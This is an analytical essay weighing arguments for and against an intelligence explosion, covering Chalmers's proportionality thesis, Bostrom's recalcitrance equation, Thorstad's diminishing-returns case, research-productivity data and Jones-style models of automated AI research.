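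All this makes it likely that better designs exist and that designers can reach some of them. Proportionality also requires the improvements to stay large, and the number of dimensions does not help with that. More dimensions may make the search longer, since designers have more directions to try. McDermott objected that no method of improvement can work without limit. Chalmers agreed that no single method was likely to lead all the way from AI to AI++, but he expected systems to keep finding new methods as they became more intelligent. His reply depends on their extra intelligence being enough to find the next method, which is very close to the thesis itself.

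The claim that humans are far from the top of the landscape has better support. Chalmers argues that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. As further evidence, Yudkowsky notes that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that people often fail a simple logic puzzle at the first attempt, despite having brains with around 10¹⁴ processing elements. He finds it remarkable that people can program computers at all with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows and outwitting one another.

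But room for improvement is only a necessary condition, since a line of machines can stall far below the best possible mind.

### Speed and numbers in place of quality

Chalmers's fallback argument is that speed and numbers could make up for a lack of quality. If gains in intelligence shrink to nothing, machines might still keep getting faster. He concluded that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his later reply, he judged that a being able to do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice.

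Much greater speed than the human brain's is possible. Yudkowsky measures speed by how many events can happen one after another, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred consecutive steps. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10¹² remarks long. A 2013 computer processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ consecutive steps in a day, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

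Yudkowsky nevertheless doubts that speed is the most important kind of gain. He ranks larger and faster minds above more numerous ones, and better-designed minds above both, because no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. In his view, people who thought much faster would still not be superintelligent. He also considers that the first advanced AI might be slow even with a large share of the world's computing power, and so be hard to speed up. He replies that such a system would have more to gain from better algorithms, but the argument then depends on quality again.

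The fallback is only a reason to expect some of the same consequences if the proportionality thesis is false, so it doesn't support the thesis either.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats an AI's thinking as something it can invest. The AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which gives it more or better thinking to invest next time. He calls the gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asks whether an AI could sustain them.

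His comparison with a nuclear pile shows why the delay between investments matters as well as their size. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

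For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer rewriting its own code to waiting for a new chip factory. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

The opposing view is that returns are logarithmic. Many problems have an exponentially large number of possible solutions, so each further gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, about 6.9 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, its return rises by less than 0.01 units. Reinvestment achieves almost nothing, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle".

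### What the evolution of the human brain shows

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and our extinct relatives. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Humans became much more capable without a hundredfold increase in hardware, which counts against any theory on which every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

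Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were worth little, the energy would be saved and brains would shrink. Over hominid history they grew instead, so better algorithms must have made larger brains more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more on it than before. But Yudkowsky concedes that the trend may have stopped recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests there has been no strong selection for brain size in recent human evolution.

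His remaining argument is that evolution should have slowed down if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve. Yet getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that these are just named points in the fossil record, and that nobody knows how much cognitive improvement lies between them. He relies more on charts of brain size over time, which look to him like a straight line or one that curves slightly upwards.

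A critic can accept these dates and argue that selection for intelligence became stronger once hominids competed mainly with their brains, which could have kept up the pace even if each improvement was harder to get. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did become stronger. His reply uses two standard approximations from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population and, if it does, takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. For a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is about 875 generations. If the advantage falls to 0.3 per cent, the probability is 0.6 per cent and the time is about 8,750 generations. So if each new mutation for intelligence had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution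 would almost have stopped.

This sets a lower limit on how much the mutations improved fitness, not on how much they improved thinking. When everyone is competing to be the cleverest, a slight advantage can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky mentions competition for mates as one way this could happen, and says we should lower our estimate of the cognitive gains to the extent that it did.

Another objection is that humans made a one-time gain when language and writing let them build on what earlier generations had learned. If this gain accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, better brains account for less of it. Yudkowsky accepts that hominids crossed some thresholds of this kind, but doubts that such a young species has crossed all the important ones. AI systems could go further in the same direction by copying themselves and transferring whole skills to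 one another. He also says that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

There is also a selection effect: even if intelligence is extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpicking, based on earlier work by Hanson. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes longer than five hours on average. The few who open them all will usually have spent similar amounts of time on each, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps towards intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short for one of these steps, so the selection effect is unlikely to be hiding a great difficulty there.

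The most serious limitation of this evidence is that natural selection worked in the same way on *Australopithecus* as on early modern humans, and no hominid ever redesigned its own brain. Yudkowsky argues that if a steady pressure produced steady gains, a pressure that grew with intelligence would produce accelerating ones. The fossil record is some evidence that steady pressure produced steady gains, but it cannot show how much more design work a mind does when it becomes more intelligent.

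The evidence from human evolution also stops at the human level. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has found a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just beyond that point, and that engineers can easily reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the wheel. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden barrier, but it doesn't address a gradual decline in returns, and a fourfold change in brain size is a small range in which to look for one.

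### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom separated how much design work gets done from how hard the next improvement is. Thorstad gives the equation from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the people running the project and the rest of the world. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more of the effort. The crossover is the point at which the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

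Let *I* be the system's intelligence. In Bostrom's simplest case, the system supplies all the optimisation power, this power equals *I*, and recalcitrance is a constant *k*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*

and the solution is exponential growth, with a doubling time of *k* ln 2. Intelligence rises by the same percentage every year. If every generation takes the same time, each is better than the last by the same ratio, so this case is the proportionality thesis with an elasticity of exactly one.

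Bostrom's second case produces the hyperbolic growth described earlier. He supposes that before the crossover, people apply a constant amount of effort *c* and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can only produce a steady percentage gain if each unit of improvement becomes easier to get. Recalcitrance must therefore fall as 1/*I*, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. If recalcitrance keeps falling in this way when the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes

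d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

The crossover is at *I* = *c*. From there, intelligence grows *n*-fold in 18 × log₂(2*n*/(*n* + 1)) months. Doubling takes 7.5 months, and the time approaches 18 months as *n* goes to infinity, which confirms two of the figures that Thorstad reports from the book. The third, 17.9 months for a thousandfold gain, is also in the book but is slightly low. The equation gives 17.97 months, and at 17.9 months the gain is only about 260-fold.

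All these times run from the crossover, which may come well after AI reaches human level. They also depend entirely on the 18-month doubling time that Bostrom assumed. In this model, intelligence always becomes infinite after one more period equal to the doubling time before the crossover, so if it had been doubling every two years, it would become infinite two years after the crossover. Bostrom offered both cases as illustrations and said that the second would break down near physical limits, if not sooner.

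Recalcitrance could also rise. The table compares four possibilities for a system that supplies all its own optimisation power. In each row, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a percentage rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Recalcitrance | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
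| Constant | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rises as the square root of *I* | 1.2 | 6.2 | 88 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 1.4 | 13 | 1,441 |

The first doubling takes about twice as long in the last row as in the first, but the thousandfold gain takes about a thousand times as long. A reason to expect fast progress just after AI reaches human level is therefore a very weak reason to expect an intelligence explosion, unless it also bears on how recalcitrance changes later.

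### Would recalcitrance stay low?

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. If the first human-level AI is a simulation of a human brain, its makers might soon find ways to simplify it so that it runs faster, or simulate other people's brains. An AI that has learned from only a small amount of text could then learn from the whole Library of Congress. Its makers could also run it on more or faster computers.

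Thorstad finds all of these plausible and agrees that the first improvements could come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expected improvements to brain simulations to meet diminishing returns before long. Humanity as a whole already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and it has increased our abilities only to a limited extent. Thorstad also argues that decades of rapid growth in computing power have brought much smaller growth in intelligence.

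A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, raised a similar objection. AI developers may have unused hardware or unread text available when their system reaches human level, but they can use up this surplus only once, and have probably done so already. The commenter concluded that the case for fast growth must depend on a huge increase in optimisation power.

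Bostrom gave two further reasons. An ordinary program might be only one insight away from superintelligence, or an AI might improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough to work on its own design. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but that without evidence they add little to the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Bostrom relied on history to argue that recalcitrance falls. He said that a doubling of intelligence every 18 months was roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with progress in software. He also supposed that roughly constant effort could produce this rate. Thorstad rejects both steps. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became that much more intelligent. The effort was not constant either, since the research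 needed for each doubling of transistors rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising strongly, and that on Bostrom's own model growth would not even be exponential.

The eighteenfold rise does not show this by itself, because it is a rise in the effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence and optimisation power were both proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth.

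Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other objection, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed number of points of intelligence, as it roughly does with chess ratings, each point took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, and recalcitrance has indeed risen. But on that scale we no longer have reason to assume that optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, because a machine that gains a few points might do twice as much design work. Changing the scale changes both quantities in the equation, so neither is conclusive alone. The outcome depends on whether the design work that machines do grows faster or more slowly than the work needed for the next improvement.

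None of these writers claimed to have measured that. Chalmers thought there was at least a "prima facie case" for an explosion if nothing intervened. Bostrom considered a fast or medium takeoff more likely, but wrote that he could not exclude a slow one and that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not well known. Yudkowsky was the most confident, but even he proposed that each side next state its assumed returns precisely enough for historical data to refute them. Their arguments make it plausible that returns stay roughly proportional for some distance beyond the human level, but do not establish whether that distance is three generations or the 49 that a hundredfold gain would take.

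## The case that returns to design capability diminish

Yudkowsky proposes that each side state precisely what returns it assumes. This is as demanding for sceptics as for believers, because "returns diminish" can mean several things, some of which are compatible with an intelligence explosion.

### Shrinking steps and better teachers

*Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012) objects that ever smaller increases converge to a limit. McDermott did not mean that humans are near the maximum possible intelligence. He accepted that machines might become somewhat more intelligent than people, and agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. He and Chalmers disagreed about how intelligent successive machines would become. Fixing δ in advance does not settle that. Nor does the fact that a shrinking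 series has a limit, because it gives no reason to expect the increases to shrink.

The superteacher parody is useful because most people are confident that a "teaching explosion" would not happen, and we can ask why. Chalmers doubted that better teachers produce proportionately better pupils. He also suggested that more ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher, and that with extraordinary teachers, the limited capacity of pupils' brains may make returns diminish.

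Designing AI differs from teaching in at least two ways. First, a teacher cannot rebuild a pupil's brain, so the brain limits the result however good the lessons are, but an AI designer can change a system's size and architecture as well as what it learns. An AI that could only write better training material for a model of fixed size would be much more like a teacher, and we should expect its returns to diminish for the same reason. Second, engineers can copy software exactly. A superteacher's pupils start with almost nothing, and many will end up worse than their teacher, whereas a machine can start from a copy of itself and keep only the changes that help, which protects against later versions being worse than earlier ones.

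Because of these differences, two causes of diminishing returns in teaching do not apply to AI design, but others may. Only facts about AI design could make Good's argument better than the parody, and neither argument includes such facts.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that the available facts point towards diminishing returns, and that defenders of an intelligence explosion have to show otherwise. He holds that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until machines are as far above us as we are above mice. He does not claim to have shown that such growth is impossible, but he thinks its defenders need to do more than show that it is physically possible or give a few suggestive reasons for it.

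A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, disputed the low prior. The commenter argued that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, and that it is not extraordinary to expect one of the more robust patterns in world history to continue roughly as before. Ord describes a 1993 economic study that found a similar pattern in population, which grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. The commenter accepted that a singularity in the economy would not by itself imply one in intelligence. Thorstad can also answer that population growth is his own example of a hyperbolic trend that ended.

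The more growth someone claims, the heavier the burden. The growth in Bostrom's hyperbolic model is far outside anything in the history of technology. Chalmers's conclusion is more modest, because he allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. A hundredfold gain in thirty years needs growth of only about 17 per cent a year, and transistor density on computer chips grew more than twice that fast for nearly half a century. At least one technology has therefore grown at the pace Chalmers needs, though such growth is unusual and transistor density is not a measure of intelligence.

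Another commenter asked why the growth has to be "sustained", since a few days of it might be enough. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst of accelerating growth would produce something like the rise in world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The alternative would be one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence, but then the argument would no longer rest on machines repeatedly improving machines. The process could be over in days if generations were short enough, but proponents would still have to show that it would continue through many generations.

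### Ideas getting harder to find

Thorstad expects growth to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find, an effect economists call fishing-out. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first catches take minutes because those fish live in shallow water and bite readily, but the remaining fish are warier and live deeper, so a catch eventually takes days or weeks.

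*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides the best evidence that returns diminish. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. Less talented researchers therefore count for less, provided they are paid less, so a fall in research productivity does not just mean that firms have hired weaker people. Because output is a percentage growth rate, the study measures whether steady exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The proportionality thesis is also about percentages, so this measure is more relevant to it than a count of patents or papers would be.

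The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad uses against Bostrom comes from this study. Because transistor density grew steadily, by about 35 per cent a year, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. The factor would be 8 on the narrowest count of relevant research across the industry, and about 350 for Intel alone, whose research grew from a tiny base. The table gives the main estimates for several fields. Its crop figures cover only research on seeds.

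| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
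| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the number of new drugs approved each year, not as percentage growth. Approvals per unit of research effort had fallen elevenfold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Thorstad cites an older estimate that begins earlier and shows a larger fall, from more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. For crops, he cites a study finding that rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in yields per acre fell by 15 per cent, so growth per dollar roughly halved.

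There are exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose by about two thirds if research on pests and weeds is included. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication increased from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then declined. Research productivity also rose at about 12 per cent of the companies that Bloom and colleagues followed for three decades. These exceptions are consistent with Thorstad's claim, which is only that ideas get harder to find beyond a certain point. But we cannot infer from the general pattern when a particular field will reach that point.

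A more serious objection is that researchers can move to a new technology when progress in an old one gets harder. Steam power gave way to electricity, and later to semiconductors, so research productivity could fall within every technology and still hold steady overall. Bloom and colleagues tested this by including the US economy as a whole, and found one of the largest falls in research productivity in the table. They acknowledge that inventing new kinds of product might be as easy as ever if nearly all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, but they consider this unlikely.

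The last column, β, measures how sharply research gets harder as a technology improves. Each doubling of a technology multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 2 to the power β. For chips, the research needed rises by about 15 per cent, the smallest increase in the table, while doubling corn yields would multiply it by almost 150. Chip research still became much less productive because chip density grew so much over the period.

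This matters for Thorstad's claim that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. Chalmers's hundredfold gain takes 49 steps of 10 per cent. The last step would take about 2.5 times as much research as the first if improving intelligence were like improving chips, and nearly six million times as much if it were like raising productivity in the US economy. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size could range from a minor obstacle to a complete barrier. We also can't look up β for intelligence, because its value depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

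### The pond and the angler

Thorstad argues that it makes no difference that all these researchers were human, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He concedes that part of the decline comes from people having to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and that machines are good at storing knowledge. But any sensible search finds a disproportionate share of the easy discoveries early, so the remaining ones will be harder for whoever continues it.

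The fish left in the pond are the same whoever is fishing, but the time until the next catch depends on the angler. An angler whose skill stays the same, human or machine, will wait longer as the pond empties. An angler who gets better after every catch may not, and in an intelligence explosion the angler does get better after every catch. Thorstad partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that AI researchers may well have greater intelligence and better memories, and that his claim is only about how much a fixed research input achieves. But if a more intelligent machine does more research in the same time, its research input is not fixed.

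How easy a discovery is also depends on who or what is searching for it. Evolution almost never found the wheel, which engineers find simple. Machines, as a new kind of researcher, might therefore find many discoveries easy that their predecessors missed, though these would eventually run out too.

So fishing-out is partly a feature of the problem, as Thorstad says, but how much it slows research depends on the researcher as well.

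The chip industry partly tests what happens when design tools improve. Engineers use computers to design chips, and computers became enormously faster between 1971 and 2014. Each generation of chips therefore helped to produce the next, which is the kind of feedback loop that arguments for an explosion rely on. Yet growth in chip density did not accelerate, even with eighteen times the research effort. This counts against the idea that any technology that helps to design its own successor will improve at an accelerating rate. It is weaker evidence about machines that could do all the design work, because the computers of that period mostly did calculation and checking for human engineers, and the work left to the engineers still limited progress however fast the computers became.

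### Less per researcher, less per unit of intelligence, less per year

Arguments about diminishing returns often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What Bloom and colleagues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed research effort yields less as a field advances | Growth per researcher over time | Large falls in almost every field |
| A more intelligent designer gains less than proportionately | Designs by more and less intelligent designers with the same resources | Nothing, as they did not compare designers by intelligence |
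| Progress slows down | The growth rate over time | Steady growth for chips, and much smaller falls elsewhere than in research productivity |

Only the claim about more intelligent designers directly contradicts the proportionality thesis, and these data provide no evidence about it. The economists weighted researchers by pay to allow for differences in talent, but they assumed that someone who earns twice as much contributes twice as much research. They did not measure what a more intelligent researcher can design.

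The data also show that progress can continue without slowing even as a fixed research effort yields less and less. For chips, rising effort offset falling research productivity for more than forty years. In the US economy, productivity growth fell by less than half while research productivity fell 41-fold. Human effort rose because firms and governments paid for it. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would have to supply the extra effort, and progress could accelerate if their research output grew faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

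Fishing-out first threatens Chalmers's claim that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+, and only then the proportionality thesis. His definition of design capacity sets no deadline, so if improvements take longer to find but remain within reach, design capacity is unaffected and each generation takes longer.

This does little to help his side, because a line of machines that takes a thousand years to reach AI++ is not an explosion. If every designer has the same deadline, fishing-out does reduce what each can create. Whether the reduction is large enough for the thesis to fail depends on how much more research a more intelligent designer can do in that time. Thorstad's evidence is about the difficulty of the research, and he would also need evidence about the designers.

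The claim about designers could be true even without fishing-out. Suppose a field is so new that all the easy discoveries remain, but every improvement depends on an experiment that takes a month. A much more intelligent designer would choose better experiments but could not run a series of them any faster, so its advantage might be small from the start. Thorstad lists bottlenecks, including delays of this kind, and physical limits as separate reasons for doubt.

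### Exponential computing and linear gains

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the capacities engineers have been improving, such as processing speed and memory. These capacities have grown exponentially, so if intelligence grew in proportion to them, present trends would already give exponential growth in intelligence. Instead, he argues, "exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in underlying capacities".

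His main evidence is a study by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, and found in each that multiplying the computing power by ten went with adding a fixed amount to performance:

- In chess, programs gained 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. That is half the gap between a master and a grandmaster.
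- In Go, they gained 246 Elo points.
- In weather forecasting, the average error in predicting the temperature three days ahead fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.
- In predicting how proteins fold, scores rose by 6.7 points out of 100, an estimate based on only five systems.
- In oil exploration, BP's success rate in offshore drilling rose by 43 percentage points, after adjusting for the fact that good sites were running out.

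This pattern arises because further improvements can require many times more computing. If a chess program has ten options at each turn, it must check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so each extra move takes ten times as much computing. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of the boxes means eight times as many of them.

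Ord, who does not mention Thorstad, objects to describing progress in chess as linear, because Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other, so a player who is four times as strong wins four games for every one lost. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of about 38 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. That is linear growth in rating, but by the standard formula it is exponential growth in strength of about 24 per cent a year, or a hundredfold every 21 years. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description is better.

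The formula also changes the estimated return on computing. A gain of 242 points multiplies strength by about four. Ten times the computing power therefore gives a chess program four times the strength, an elasticity of 0.6. Thompson and colleagues report an elasticity of only 0.05, but they calculated it from the ratings themselves. Since the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, a percentage change in a rating has no fixed meaning. (The Go figure is harder to convert, because the ratings come from a different formula based on players' ranks.)

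An elasticity of 0.6 is still less than proportionate, so Ord's point saves the case for exponential growth but not for proportionality. A defender of proportionality could change the measure again, from single games to matches that last until one player is two wins ahead. Ignoring draws, the odds of winning such a match are the square of the odds of winning a game, so ten times the computing power multiplies them by about sixteen, an elasticity of 1.2. The programs are the same, and there is no obvious reason to prefer single games to matches as a measure of skill.

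Thorstad's argument is stronger for weather forecasting. An error in degrees has a natural zero and is not a logarithm of anything more basic. Between 1972 and 2017, the error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Thompson and colleagues compared percentage changes in error with percentage changes in computing power, and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an error about 8 per cent smaller. At that rate, halving the error takes about 300 million times as much computing. The protein and drilling results are less informative because those measures stop at 100, so neither could have shown exponential growth for long, however good the systems became.

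All these figures measure returns on computing power, whereas the proportionality thesis is about returns on the intelligence of designers, who can also improve the algorithms. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the strength of chess programs, but algorithms improved over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate. In chess, better design has replaced a very large amount of hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention a later estimate that a modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer that could examine 200 million positions a second to beat him.

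The study therefore supports Thorstad against the argument that intelligence must be improving exponentially because hardware is. He makes a similar point about scaling laws, which relate an AI model's error rate to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. By the leading estimates, performance also improves less than proportionately as these increase. But someone can expect more intelligent designers to find better algorithms without assuming that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves.

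### A scale for designers and their designs

Thorstad anticipated the objection that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor measures of intelligence. He replied that critics were welcome to supply better measures that show consistent exponential growth, and that nobody had supplied a plausible one. That reply is no longer strong. Playing strength is a reasonable measure of chess ability, but METR's time horizon is a much broader measure, and in 2026 Ord described it as having grown exponentially or perhaps faster in recent years.

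His other demand is harder to meet. Anyone who says that machines have become millions of times more intelligent has to explain what that means, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. They also have to explain why a machine several orders of magnitude above us on that scale would have the extraordinary powers people attribute to it.

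Chess shows why this is difficult. With an elasticity of 0.6, the 33-million-fold growth in transistors that Thorstad cites would make a chess program about 35,000 times as strong, a gain of about 1,800 rating points. The same gap separates Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has achieved, from an amateur rated a little below 1100. On this scale, human players already differ from one another by a factor of tens of thousands, even though a gain of that size sounds like an explosion. A hundredfold gain, Chalmers's illustrative figure for AI++, is only 800 points, which is the difference between Carlsen and a strong club player and far less than the difference between a human and a mouse.

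On a scale where intelligence grows quickly, each doubling is therefore easier to achieve but represents a smaller change in what a system can do, so more doublings are needed to reach anything that could be called AI++. Ord's point about logarithms refutes the claim that progress in chess is really linear, but defenders of the proportionality thesis still face this trade-off between the speed of growth and the significance of each doubling.

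A defender of the proportionality thesis needs a single scale, chosen in advance, on which designers who score 10 per cent higher produce systems that score at least 10 per cent higher. Chess strength cannot be that scale, because being better at chess does not make a program better at designing chess programs. METR's time horizon is more promising, since many of its tasks involve software and so does much of AI research. But a rising time horizon shows only that AI systems are improving, and most of that improvement comes from the work of people with growing budgets. To test the thesis, someone would have to give AI systems with different time horizons the same computing power and deadline, ask each to build a successor, and compare the successors' time horizons. Thorstad's evidence includes no such comparison, and the closest Chalmers comes is contrasting Turing with an average person.

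## How progress can accelerate although ideas get harder to find

Most economists who model AI research accept that ideas get harder to find. Instead of comparing designers in this way, they ask whether AI systems could supply extra research faster than the difficulty rises.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress could accelerate even as each improvement takes more research. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make AI efficient enough to run two such systems on the same computers. If the next two doublings of efficiency take six and 18 papers, two systems need three months for the first and four systems need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. But if the number of papers rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half,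 the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If this continued, the intervals would add up to eight months, when the number of systems would become infinite.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The number of systems doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, and slows down if it grows by more.

### Jones's equation

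The toy model is a simple case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before he worked with Bloom on research productivity. Jones wanted to explain the growth of technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. The symbols on the right are:

- *A* is the level of technology. In the AI version, it is efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems of a given ability can do with a given amount of computing.
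- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures duplication. People who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work, so λ is usually below one. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures fishing-out, as in the study by Bloom and his colleagues.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β). If the number of human researchers stays the same, this rate falls as technology improves, so growth is slower than exponential. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and the first ten together take about 75 times as long as the first alone.

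If research labour grows by a steady percentage each year, technology settles into growing at λ/β times that percentage. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. It is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The effort has to be cumulative because technology builds on all the work done so far. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling a workforce overnight does not double the level of technology overnight. They count 200 people working for a year as twice as much effort as 100 people working for a year.

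### When AI does the research

In Jones's model, the number of researchers comes from outside the equation. Ord shows what changes if AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it:

*L* = *C* · *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

and the percentage growth rate becomes δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ − β). With computing power fixed, a doubling of *A* now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when *r* is greater than one.

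Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas Forethought uses it for the returns to research, as does the rest of this discussion. Both quantities have a threshold of one, but they otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, the returns to research are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

The table compares three values of β, with λ fixed at 0.6, the median value that Davidson and Houlden use for duplication in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Times are multiples of the first doubling time.

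| β | *r* | Researchers needed to keep growth steady, per doubling of *A* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 | Time for 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.78 times as many | 0.93 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 times as many | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.38 times as many | 1.11 | 16.7 | 64 | 197 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, since steady growth takes ever more researchers. But each doubling of *A* also doubles the number of AI researchers, which is more than enough to sustain steady growth in the first row and not enough in the last.

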